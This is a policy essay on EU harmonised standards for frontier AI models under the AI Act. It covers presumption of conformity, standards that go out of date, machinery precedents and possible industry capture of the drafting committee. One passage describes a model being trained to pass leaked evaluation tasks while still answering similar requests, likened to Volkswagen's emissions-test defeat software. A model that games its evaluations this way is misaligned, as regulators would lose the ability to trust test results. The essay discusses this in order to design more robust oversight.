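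CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that they had consulted organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission could also refuse to cite a faulty standard, but it was under pressure from the same delay, and needing a standard by a certain date makes it harder to reject one. The process remains hard to follow from outside. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announces a request to the Commission on that point, dated 27 November 2026.

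EN 18286 does not seem to have needed the shortcut, since its catalogue entry lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its citation.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Legislators moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and the European Parliamentary Research Service names the missing standards as one of the reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates. Companies that had prepared for August had already paid for the work, while those that had waited got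 another sixteen months.

Under its 2025 terms, the request expires on 28 February 2027, after which CEN and CENELEC have no legal basis for offering standards under it. The Commission can extend it only by adopting a new request, which CEN-CENELEC warns in its training slides is "not a quick exercise". With most of the standards still in development in October, the Commission will probably have to extend it.

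### How the precise clause ages

Machinery committees can work at this pace because the hazards they deal with change slowly. A press crushes a hand in much the same way as it did fifteen years ago. The Commission cited the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 on 8 April 2011, its list of January 2023 gave no date for withdrawal, and the edition is still current.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before the Commission made its first AI request. Between the Commission's review of the drafts in February 2025 and the emergency measures that October, Anthropic alone released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Any test in those drafts that depended on what models could do in February would have needed rechecking by the autumn.

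The verifiable clause above could go out of date. Its tasks might become a poor guide to the danger, since even biosecurity experts have misjudged how fast models improve. The test is also designed for a person who asks questions and writes a plan. If the product becomes an agent that can run analysis software and place orders, it may help in ways that a written plan wouldn't show.

The tasks might also leak. A provider that knows them can train its model to refuse those exact requests and pass the test, even if the model still answers similar ones. A committee can publish its method for timing a saw blade because the blade cannot adapt to the test, but a product that contains software can be programmed to detect one. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the standard emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes properly only while it was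 running. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but it makes the test harder for outsiders to reproduce, and reproducibility is another of the Commission's criteria. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the procedure and the way of setting the difficulty, and let an independent body hold the tasks and replace them.

Whatever the cause, correcting a test takes a long time. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to its citation, even though everyone was in a hurry. A new test would take about as long even if somebody wrote it immediately. Meanwhile, a provider whose model passed the old test would keep the presumption of conformity, and an authority that distrusted the result would have to argue against a standard the Commission had approved.

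An old test is more useful than a vague clause, even in a fast-moving field. The vague clause never goes out of date, because it doesn't commit anyone to a method, but a provider that follows it has shown very little. Passing an old test at least shows that the provider's model was below a known limit under known conditions, and an inspector can see what is missing from the test and say so.

### Ways to keep a standard current

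In CEN's system, moving tests into an annex does little by itself to make them quicker to change, because an annex that contains requirements is part of the standard, and changing it takes the usual enquiry and vote. The common proposal to keep stable principles in the main text and put fast-changing tests in annexes would therefore work only if the tests were in a separate document. If the standard referred to that document without a date, the newest edition would always apply, but the Commission would be giving legal effect to texts it had never assessed. If the reference had a date, every new edition would need a revised standard and a new citation.

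CEN can also publish a technical specification, which needs no public enquiry and which CEN reviews within three years. But following a technical specification gives no presumption of conformity, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as a European standard, and a technical specification is not a European standard.

That may be acceptable for test methods. The cited standard could set the limit and the conditions any test must meet, and technical specifications could offer methods that meet those conditions for now. Providers could use a better method as soon as one appeared.

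The conditions can be precise without naming a method. Factories check a light curtain with a test rod, typically 30 millimetres thick if the curtain has to detect hands. If the curtain misses the rod, nobody relies on it, whatever technology it uses. A test of a model could include an equivalent check, in which a third group of testers gets help from a human specialist instead of the model. If this group did not do much better than the group with only the internet, the test could not detect real help, and a pass would not count.

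This rule would work as well for a model released in 2030 as for a current one. It would raise the number of testers from 240 to 360, and it would not catch a model that had learned to refuse only the test's own tasks. But it would catch a test that was too easy or too hard to show anything, which is probably the most common way for a test to fail as models and tasks change.

The Commission could also write the rules itself, as common specifications, which give a presumption of conformity and which it could revise without waiting for a committee to reach consensus. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Under the 2024 text of Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate.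 It therefore cannot adopt them for general-purpose models while it puts off requesting a standard.

Reform of the general law on standardisation, Regulation 1025/2012, will take longer. Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the Commission's proposal of October 2026, which will probably take a year or more. Machine builders would welcome the proposal's four-year target for writing a standard, but a test of a frontier model that took four years to write would be out of date before anyone used it. For models, how long it takes to revise a standard matters more than how long it takes to write the first edition, and the target doesn't cover revisions.

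The Commission can write a better request than the one for high-risk systems without waiting for the reform. It could ask for a durable standard with limits and conditions for tests, and for separate technical specifications with the methods. It could make the request valid for five years or more, since the 2025 one ran for only twenty months and left no room for revisions. It could also decide in advance when a test stops giving a presumption of conformity. Its list of cited machinery standards already has a column for the date on which that presumption ends. The column was empty for ISO 12100 in 2023, but the Commission could fill it in for a test of a frontier model on the day it cites the standard.

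## Presumption of conformity: what it grants and when it is deserved

Citing a standard changes who has to prove what. Suppose an inspector doubts that the blade of a circular saw stops soon enough. If the maker designed the brake in its own way, the maker has to show from its technical file that the brake meets the law. If the maker followed the cited saw standard, the inspector has to assume that the brake meets the law and needs evidence to conclude otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

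### What the inspector can still argue

The inspector can still successfully challenge the saw in three ways. The blade may take fourteen seconds to stop instead of ten, which means the maker did not follow the standard and the presumption never arose. The fault may be in something the standard doesn't cover, such as a wireless remote control, in which case the maker must prove its case as if there were no standard. Finally, the saw may match the standard in every detail and still be dangerous.

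Strictly speaking, only the last argument rebuts the presumption. It is also the hardest to make, because the inspector has to show that a limit the Commission accepted is too lax for this saw. *Earth Moving Machinery* (2015), a safety alert from the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains that authorities must presume a product compliant unless they have good reason to believe otherwise.

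Article 40 of the AI Act extends the presumption to general-purpose models, with the same limit. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a model that conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, is presumed to comply only "to the extent that those standards cover" the provider's obligations. A provider that followed only a standard on biological risks would not be presumed to meet its obligations on cyber offence.

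### Certificates, codes and common specifications

People often confuse the presumption with other ways of showing that a product is safe.

| Instrument | Who writes or issues it | What it does for a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Gives a presumption for the duties it covers |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Give the same presumption |
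| Code of Practice | Independent experts, invited by the AI Office | Offers a recognised way to argue compliance, without a presumption |
| Private certificate, for example for ISO/IEC 42001 | An auditing company | Serves as evidence, without a presumption |

A presumption of conformity arises by law, without anyone issuing it, as soon as a product follows the cited standard. The manufacturer usually judges for itself whether the product does. A certificate, by contrast, is a statement someone makes about a particular product or company after examining it.

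Common specifications are slightly less voluntary than standards. Under the 2024 text of Article 41, a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. A provider that ignores a harmonised standard must still show that it complies with the Act, but it does not have to show that its solution is equivalent to the standard.

The Code's effect is mostly practical. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other providers could expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when setting fines. But if it doubts that a signatory has done enough, the signatory has to convince it otherwise.

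The Act also lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. Read literally, that wording could end the Code's role for every duty as soon as a standard covered one of them. The sensible reading is that a standard replaces the Code only for the duties it covers, and the Commission could say so in its standardisation request.

General-purpose models have no CE mark and no conformity assessment before release. The presumption of conformity can decide whether a saw's maker needs a notified body, but for a model it would matter only after release, when the AI Office asks questions.

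### Why ISO 12100 alone is not enough

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), which lists the cited machinery standards, explains how far each type gives a presumption of conformity. Type-A standards such as ISO 12100 provide an essential framework, but following them alone "does not give a full presumption of conformity".

For example, a press maker that has followed only ISO 12100 has listed the hazards and reduced the risks in the right order. But ISO 12100 does not specify how far the light curtain must stand from the ram, so if an inspector asks why it is 90 centimetres away, the maker has to justify that distance on its own.

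A maker that also followed ISO 13855, the type-B standard on positioning safeguards, has a presumption of conformity for the light curtain's distance, as long as a type-C standard or its own risk assessment shows that a light curtain is adequate for this press. If it followed the type-C standard for presses, the committee has already chosen the safeguards and their performance levels, and the presumption extends to every legal requirement the standard covers, provided the maker has also done its own risk assessment. Hand-fed presses are on the directive's list of especially dangerous machines, so a maker that followed only ISO 12100 would also have to involve a notified body.

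A standard for how frontier companies assess risks, and in what order they reduce them, would be the counterpart of ISO 12100. Under the Commission's reasoning about machines, it should not give a full presumption of conformity. But Article 55 requires little more than such a process, so a committee could plausibly claim that a process standard covers the whole article. A provider could then gain the full presumption without meeting any limit on what its model does. To prevent this, the Commission could attach the type-A note to the citation of any such standard.

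### James Elliott: a private standard as EU law

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, have shaped the legal status of harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), began with a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The builder laid the floors on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings later made the building unusable, and the builder spent 1.5 million euros on repairs and sued the supplier. An Irish court found that pyrite, a mineral that can swell, had caused the damage, and that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly in its sulphur content.

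Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a harmonised standard, given that a private association had written it. The Court of Justice held that it could. A cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", because a product that meets its provisions gets the presumption of conformity. Private bodies draft these standards, but the Commission initiates and monitors the work, and a standard has legal effect only once the Commission has published its reference.

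In the same judgment, the Court held that the presumption's only purpose is to let products circulate freely in the EU. A national court deciding a contract dispute does not have to apply it, and may accept evidence from tests that differ from those in the standard and were carried out at other times. If that reasoning carries over to the AI Act, a provider that followed a cited standard would be in a strong position against the AI Office but a much weaker one against a customer suing over a faulty product.

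The Court also recalled its 2014 ruling against Germany, which had imposed extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. A government that finds a cited standard too weak cannot simply add its own rule, so a great deal depends on how well the EU corrects its standards.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to interpret the phrase "part of EU law". The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) interprets it as concerning only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend when the Court used the same idea to decide a question about public access.

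### Public.Resource.Org: the right to read the standard

Standards bodies finance part of their work by selling standards. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two non-profit organisations, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that people have an overriding interest in being able to read harmonised standards because these are part of EU law. CEN and CENELEC pointed out in a news item, *ECJ* (2024), that the judgment did not call copyright itself into question.

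The judgment is more awkward for frontier models than for toys, because the models' test tasks may have to stay secret. The EU's law on access to documents covers only documents that the institutions hold, and it makes an exception for public security. So a standard would probably be compatible with the judgment if its procedure and limits were public and an independent body kept the test tasks secret. A standard with a secret pass mark would be hard to reconcile with the judgment.

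### How machinery law deals with a bad standard

An authority that finds a dangerous machine can restrict or ban it under the safeguard procedure, even if the machine follows a cited standard. The authority informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. Sweden, for example, banned a machine that sets up bowling pins. The Commission upheld the ban, and the EU's General Court dismissed the manufacturer's challenge in September 2021 (minutes of the European Commission's *Machinery Expert Group meeting*, 2021).

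The safeguard procedure deals with one product. If the fault is in the standard, the Machinery Directive allows a national government or the Commission to raise a formal objection. After consulting a committee of national representatives, the Commission can withdraw the standard's citation or keep it with a restriction, a published warning that certain clauses give no presumption of conformity.

Only five of the several hundred citations in the 2023 list have a restriction. One concerns a standard for forestry machines that allowed the first step to be up to 700 millimetres above the ground instead of 550. The Commission objected that people might slip or fall, and cited the standard without that provision.

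### The driver's field of view

The best-documented correction concerns excavators, loaders and other earth-moving machines, whose drivers cannot see all of the ground around them. The general standard for these machines, EN 474-1, relied on a visibility test in ISO 5006. Originally the test checked only what the driver could see on a circle 12 metres from the machine. According to KAN (2010), the 2006 edition added a check in which testers place a rod 1.5 metres high one metre from the machine, and no more than 30 centimetres of it may be hidden. Manufacturers and safety organisations worked together on this improvement.

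The new test still had a large gap. It required no visibility between one metre and 12 metres, as Malcolm Kent of the British manufacturers' association pointed out in iVT International, although in practice drivers could see much of that area. Machines with significant rear blind spots could pass. The 1.5-metre rod was also taller than a crouching worker, so a driver might see the rod but not the worker.

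After fatal accidents in Germany involving machines that followed EN 474-1, a German citizen sent two petitions to the European Parliament, arguing that the drivers could not see enough. The Commission took up the complaint and notified a formal objection on 27 March 2014, according to CECE (2017), the European association of construction equipment manufacturers. *Engins de terrassement* (2015), in the French journal Hygiène et sécurité du travail, reports that a majority in the two bodies the Commission consulted supported the objection.

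The European Commission published the decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27*, on 8 January 2015. It concluded that machines built to the standard did not give drivers enough visibility to work without risk to themselves or others. According to the British regulator, the Commission also thought the number of accidents was unacceptable and the ISO test took too little account of modern visibility aids.

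The Commission kept the citation but excluded clause 5.8.1, on the operator's field of view. From 28 January 2015, a manufacturer that followed the clause still had to show, using its own risk assessment and the state of the art, that operators could see enough. The British regulator recommended printing a map of the machine's blind spots in the manual, based on an object 1.2 metres high and 30 centimetres wide, about the size of a crouching person.

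Machines already on the market kept their presumption of conformity. The manufacturers' guide, CECE's *What to do with the restriction of harmonised standard EN 474-1:2006* (2016), stresses that the warning was not retroactive and did not mean that the machines were dangerous. It also notes that no market surveillance authority had ever taken safeguard action against an earth-moving machine over visibility.

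Repairing the standard took much longer than restricting it. In early 2014 the group that coordinates the national authorities proposed five changes, including shortening the rod to one metre and banning systems in which the driver looks into one mirror to see another. ISO included them in 2017, according to CECE's *Operators field of view*. The Commission later narrowed the warning to hydraulic excavators. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) kept that warning and added another about quick couplers, which attach buckets and other tools, because the standard required no active warning when a tool was badly attached. An edition without restrictions joined the list on 2 August 2023, more than nine years after the objection.

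Small corrections can still stall. In October 2025 CECE (2025) complained about delays to an amendment to one clause of the same standard. The clause contained a test that manufacturers could not carry out safely or practically. Two of the Commission's outside consultants had rejected the draft amendment for different reasons, and the second wanted changes that would have reopened all thirteen parts of the series. CECE has an interest in lighter checks, but its account fits the history of the field-of-view clause.

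The first correction started with visible accidents. A person died beside a machine, and anyone could find the blind spot by sitting in the driver's seat. The gap between one metre and 12 metres had been in the text since 2006. The experts who drafted the text, the national bodies that voted on it and the Commission could all have objected. National inspectors had also let the machines pass, perhaps partly because the presumption required them to.

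A flaw in a standard can sometimes be shown without evidence of accidents. The Commission cited none when it objected to the high step on forestry machines. But everyone understands how people fall off a step, so a reader could spot the mistake from the step's height alone.

### Four premises

The argument for granting the presumption rests on four premises:

1. The standard covers the relevant hazards.
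2. Somebody can verify that a product complies.
3. The hazard is stable, so a result from the day of the test remains valid.
4. If the standard is wrong, failures come to light in time to correct it.

If all four premises hold, an authority loses little by assuming that a product is safe, and nobody has to argue each case from the beginning. For the earth-moving machines, the second and third premises held. The first did not, because the test left out part of the ground. The fourth held and allowed the authorities to repair the first, but this happened slowly, and people died in the meantime. The fourth premise is therefore the most important one for a committee to protect, because authorities can correct a mistake in a standard's coverage if somebody notices the consequences.

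Now suppose the Commission has cited a standard for frontier models that includes tests for several dangers. In one test, untrained people try to write a workable plan for a biological weapon with the model's help. A provider's model passes every test in March and goes on sale. In July a university team connects the same model, with its weights unchanged, to a free program that lets it run biological design software, check its own results and work for days at a time. Untrained testers using the model with this program write workable plans far more often than the standard allows.

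Something similar, though harmless, happened in 2022. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions in an arithmetic test raised an existing OpenAI model's score from 18 to 79 percent. Anyone who had tested the model with plain questions would have badly underestimated it.

The standard covered biological weapons but not this way of using the model. A press committee can work out the hazards of a press by following its moving parts and consulting decades of accident records. A committee for frontier models has no moving parts to follow and no such records, and has to guess which tools people will connect next year. Its list of hazards could have the right headings, as the July model shows, and still miss how the harm would occur.

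An inspector could repeat the March test and get the same result, so compliance is verifiable in the narrow sense. The excavators show that this is not enough, because anyone could verify that they had passed, but the test itself had a gap.

Evidence to rebut the presumption is harder to gather for a model than for a machine. An inspector can check a saw blade's stopping time in an afternoon. For a model, the AI Office might have to repeat the whole trial, while the provider already holds most of the evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the authority does little harm when evidence is easy to gather, but for frontier models it could mean that few people ever challenge a pass.

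Stability is the premise that fails most clearly, because a new tool or a better prompt can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one without any change to the model. Machines are not perfectly stable either. The field-of-view test for excavators fell behind partly because cameras improved. But better cameras only raised what people could reasonably demand of an excavator, whereas a better tool makes the model itself more dangerous in use.

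Whether a problem is discovered in time depends on the danger. A model that had become much better at hacking might leave traces within weeks, although investigators may struggle to show which model the attackers used. A biological weapon might give no warning before the first disaster, and manipulation might never be discovered.

Frontier models have one advantage over excavators. Thousands of people try to make a popular model misbehave as soon as it comes out, and some publish what they find. The university team found the dangerous ability before anybody used it, but nothing guarantees that outside testers will always do so. The Act's incident reporting might not bring such a discovery to the AI Office, because the Act defines a serious incident as one in which harm has already occurred. A standard could close that gap by requiring providers to report a dangerous ability as soon as they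 learn of it, whoever found it.

### Scope, expiry and a duty to update

Defenders of the presumption can reply that these failures are reasons to limit it, and that the law already has the tools.

The simplest limit is a narrow scope. Annex Z could state that the test covers only the provider's duty to evaluate whether the model, as a chat service without extra tools, helps with planning a biological weapon. The presumption would then never have applied to the July set-up, and the provider would have to show what it had done about that risk. This is the best reply, and it follows machinery practice closely. Providers would gain little from following so narrow a standard, so some may not bother. That seems acceptable, since they would still have to meet the rest of Article 55 by other means.

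Expiry dates help with stability, and the Commission already uses them for machinery standards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), the latest update, repeals the whole list of standards on the day the Machinery Regulation takes over. Manufacturers usually get time to adapt. When the Commission replaced a group of machinery standards in April 2022, it let manufacturers rely on the old ones for another eighteen months. A test of a frontier model is unlikely to remain informative for that long, so six or twelve months would be more reasonable. Even then, an expiry date would not have caught a model that passed in March and became dangerous in July.

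The standard could deal with that case by making the presumption depend on a duty to update after release. The provider would have to watch for new tools and techniques, repeat the test when one appears that could plausibly change the result, and add safeguards if the model now fails. From the day it neglected this duty, it would no longer be following the standard, and the presumption would lapse without any decision by the Commission.

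The word "plausibly" is the weak point, since the provider would decide whether a new tool mattered. An independent body, perhaps the one that keeps the test tasks, could publish a list of tools and techniques that trigger a new test. Providers would then know when they had to retest, and an inspector could check whether they had done so by the deadline.

With all of these limits, the presumption seems deserved for particular tests on models the provider hosts. A committee would probably struggle to justify one for Article 55 as a whole, because nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might become dangerous or promise to detect them in time.

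### What the AI Office could do in July

The presumption would not prevent the AI Office from acting on the university team's discovery. Under the 2024 text of the Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can then carry out its own evaluation of the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk without first proving that the provider broke the standard or the Act.

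If the Commission tried to fine a provider that had followed the standard, the provider could reasonably argue that it had met its duties until July, and the Commission would find it hard to show otherwise. If the provider then refused to reduce the risk, the Commission could fine it for the refusal. This seems fair, since it protects a company that followed the standard without leaving the public exposed to the risk.

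The Commission would also have to correct the standard, or the next model would pass the same test. The Machinery Directive gives the Commission the right to object to a standard, but the general regulation on standardisation mentions only national governments and the European Parliament. The Commission might therefore have to wait for one of them to object. In the excavator case, more than nine months passed between the objection and the warning, which would be too slow for a frontier model. The reform proposed in October 2026 is a chance to let the Commission suspend a test within days while it consults.

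A restriction should also work differently for models. Leaving older excavators alone made sense because they were already on building sites and would have been expensive to rebuild. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider's duties under Article 55 continue for as long as it offers the model. The Commission could therefore end the presumption for every hosted model on the same day, including those that passed the test before the mistake was discovered.

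None of this would help much if the provider had published the weights in March, because the free program would work with every copy. A pass in March would then have to hold for years against tools that nobody had yet built. No test in the standard could show that, so the presumption should not cover publishing weights.

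## Industry capture: who writes the standard, and how one would tell

A cited standard gives a presumption of conformity, so anyone who influences its wording also influences what the AI Office can demand. For both machines and AI models, the people with the strongest reason to join the drafting committee work for companies that will have to follow the standard. Critics often call this capture, but researchers who study regulation use the word more narrowly, in a sense that evidence can confirm or refute.

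### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Later writers paid more attention to the opposite case, in which companies weaken a rule that should protect the public.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it, and show that the industry worked for the change and probably caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss complain that researchers often skip most of this work. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from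 weak capture, which only reduces the good a rule does.

By this definition, a committee can include industry engineers without being captured. The press committee needed people who knew how fast a ram falls and how valves fail, and many of those people work for press makers. Relying on them becomes risky when nobody else on the committee can check what they say.

A company can also get its way without a majority. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about their influence on international standards. The European companies generally had more influence on product standards. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to European national bodies, which passed on information early and then presented a single position, while the American system was fragmented. A count of committee members is therefore weak evidence for or against capture.

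### A documented case: measuring cigarette smoke

European law caps the tar in a cigarette's smoke at 10 milligrams, measured by ISO methods. In the ISO test, a machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves open the ventilation holes in the filter, so air dilutes the smoke. Smokers tend to cover the holes with their lips or fingers and take larger, more frequent puffs. In 2018 the Dutch public-health institute RIVM tested 100 brands with a method that blocks the holes, and nearly all of them exceeded the European limits.

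In 2001 Stella Bialous and Derek Yach traced the origins of the ISO method, using internal company documents that American lawsuits had made public. They found that cigarette makers had worked through CORESTA, a research association the industry funds, to supply the science and test methods behind ISO's tobacco standards.

This case comes close to fully meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition. The public needed a test that resembled smoking, the committee adopted one that understated what smokers inhale, and the documents link that choice to the companies that gained from it. Without the lawsuits, outsiders could have shown that the test was poor but would have struggled to show who was responsible. The World Health Organization later set up its own network of laboratories, which published a method that tests cigarettes with the holes blocked.

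### Two counts of the AI committee

Nobody has comparable documents for JTC 21. The public argument has mostly been about who its members are, and the two available membership counts seem to conflict.

| | Campaigners' count | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | 14 to 31 March 2025 |
| Who did it | Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying | The committee's task group on inclusiveness, under a trade union chair |
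| Method | Searched LinkedIn and other websites for people involved in the committee | Asked the committee's members and experts |
| People covered | 143 | Not stated by the Commission |
| Result | 55% from corporations and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identifies 54 people on the committee from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The researchers could not confirm every membership and acknowledge that the list is incomplete. They see no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, which seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat.

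The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people were among them, the true share from corporations and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39 to 68 percent, depending on the affiliations of the other 57.

The questionnaire asked about country, gender, past experience and the interest each expert represents, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Respondents classified themselves, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2025), whose representative chairs the task group, wrote that it would compare the answers with attendance at the committee's plenary meetings. That would be a useful check, because an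 expert who registers but never attends counts as much in a survey as one who attends regularly.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. The campaigners grouped consultants with corporations, while the questionnaire's results have a category for independents. Of the 143 people the campaigners counted, 65 came from neither corporations nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, they and the 65 others would have made up a majority of the same 143 people.

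Several of the campaigners' anonymous sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Nobody has published evidence on how common this is, and outsiders can't tell, because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited the questionnaire to show that other groups made up more than half, but also said that it held no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

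### Who does the work

The campaigners' figures support their claim about industry better than their claim about large technology companies. Nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate members, about 13 people, worked for American corporations, as many as came from civil society. More than half of the corporate members were European.

Their better evidence is about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told them that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, a list of 143 names is a poor guide to who has influence. The campaigners also found listed editors for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of these editors worked for companies. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed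 on, but usually has a good deal of influence on that position.

The small drafting groups that CEN and CENELEC introduced in October 2025 probably made this worse. They drew on experts who were already active, which favours organisations that can afford to take part.

### Looking for capture in the text

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that lets a company choose its own objectives. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told the campaigners that American technology companies had pushed hard to use it for the AI Act's quality-management duty. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. Adopting it would have shifted the European text from risks to people towards risks to the company. There is therefore a plausible account of how the public interest was at stake, a likely beneficiary and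 some testimony about who pushed for the standard.

But the Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. On this evidence, some companies tried to steer the text and failed.

Even so, the dispute over the attempt delayed work on the quality-management standard by more than a year, according to the campaigners. Some of their interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, and the missing standards were later one reason why legislators postponed the high-risk duties. A company can therefore gain from a standard that never arrives. This would count as capture only if someone could show intent, and so far there is only suspicion.

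In a standard for frontier models, the evidence of industry capture would probably be in a small technical change. Suppose a working group drafts a biological-risk test in which untrained people have eight hours to write a plan, with or without a model's help, and the final text gives them two. The change has a respectable reason, since it cuts testing from 1,920 hours to 480. But with so little time, hardly anyone in either group may succeed, in which case every model passes.

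To tell whether this was capture, one would first add a third group helped by a human specialist and check whether the shorter test can still detect real help. If it cannot, the public has lost something. One would then look at who proposed two hours and what they knew. A provider whose internal trials showed its model becoming useful after five hours would have had a strong motive to propose two. If a health ministry had proposed the same length to save money, the standard would be just as bad, but it would not be a case of capture.

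A mistake of this kind can also make a standard too strict. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports that participation and influence in standards committees are unbalanced, and warns that standards could keep start-ups out of the market. An established provider might welcome an expensive test that a smaller rival could not afford, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. This is less of a worry for systemic-risk duties, which fall on only a handful of companies, than for hiring software. Kilian has an interest in the matter, since he sits on the board of the German AI association and heads a company that tests AI.

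CEN's record of comments and responses already contains most of the evidence needed to tell whether industry has captured a standard, but CEN's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that take part.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, and that the Commission must therefore ensure that people can see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to have consultants name their clients. It also asked for a more balanced membership. It based these requests on the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

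The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the Court's reasoning does not apply to drafts or minutes. It said that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the texts and sell the finished standards. It also argued that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. The Commission added that seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee, that it had reviewed all the drafts itself, and that governments and Parliament could object to a standard after it was cited.

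In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed this reply but said important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she points out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to documents from the drafting stage.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gives the standards a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and is working to give civil society a larger part in the process. Anjinho also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has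 to make the standards bodies more open.

This outcome clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't show whether anyone has captured JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC are private associations outside the Ombudsman's remit.

The Commission was right about conflicts of interest, because a rule that kept every AI provider off the committee would leave it without much of the knowledge it needs. That does not justify hiding who the providers' experts are. Copyright does not cover an employer's name, and a list of organisations without personal names would reveal little personal data. The argument that drafts are not yet law is stronger, but companies exert their influence during drafting. A rule that released the comments on the day of citation would respect the Commission's legal point and still give outsiders the evidence.

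### Who pushes back in machinery

Press makers also have the strongest interest in the press standard, and machinery committees have always included many of their engineers. Machinery and AI committees differ in their other members.

Accident insurers are the most unusual of these. In Germany, employers must pay contributions to statutory insurers, which cover the cost when a press crushes somebody's hand, so the insurers lose money on a weak standard. They see the claims, inspect factories and run their own laboratory, IFA, so a manufacturer cannot easily mislead them about how often light curtains fail. Labour inspectors know how people use machines in practice, and can ban a machine. Companies that buy presses are also part of industry, but they want few accidents and little downtime, so they don't always side with the manufacturers.

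Trade unions contribute operators' knowledge to the writing of standards. Fabio Strambi and colleagues developed a procedure in Italy, with union support, in which small groups of people who use a machine such as a forklift truck go through their work step by step and list the problems. The organisers pass the results to the standards committee.

The Machinery Directive obliges governments to let employers and unions influence the standards at national level, and Germany founded KAN, a permanent organisation, in 1994 partly for that purpose. Employers, unions and the state have five seats each, and the insurers' umbrella organisation and the standards body DIN have one each. KAN's staff read drafts, commission studies and prepare common positions. KAN has no vote at CEN, so its view counts only as far as it persuades the German committee at DIN.

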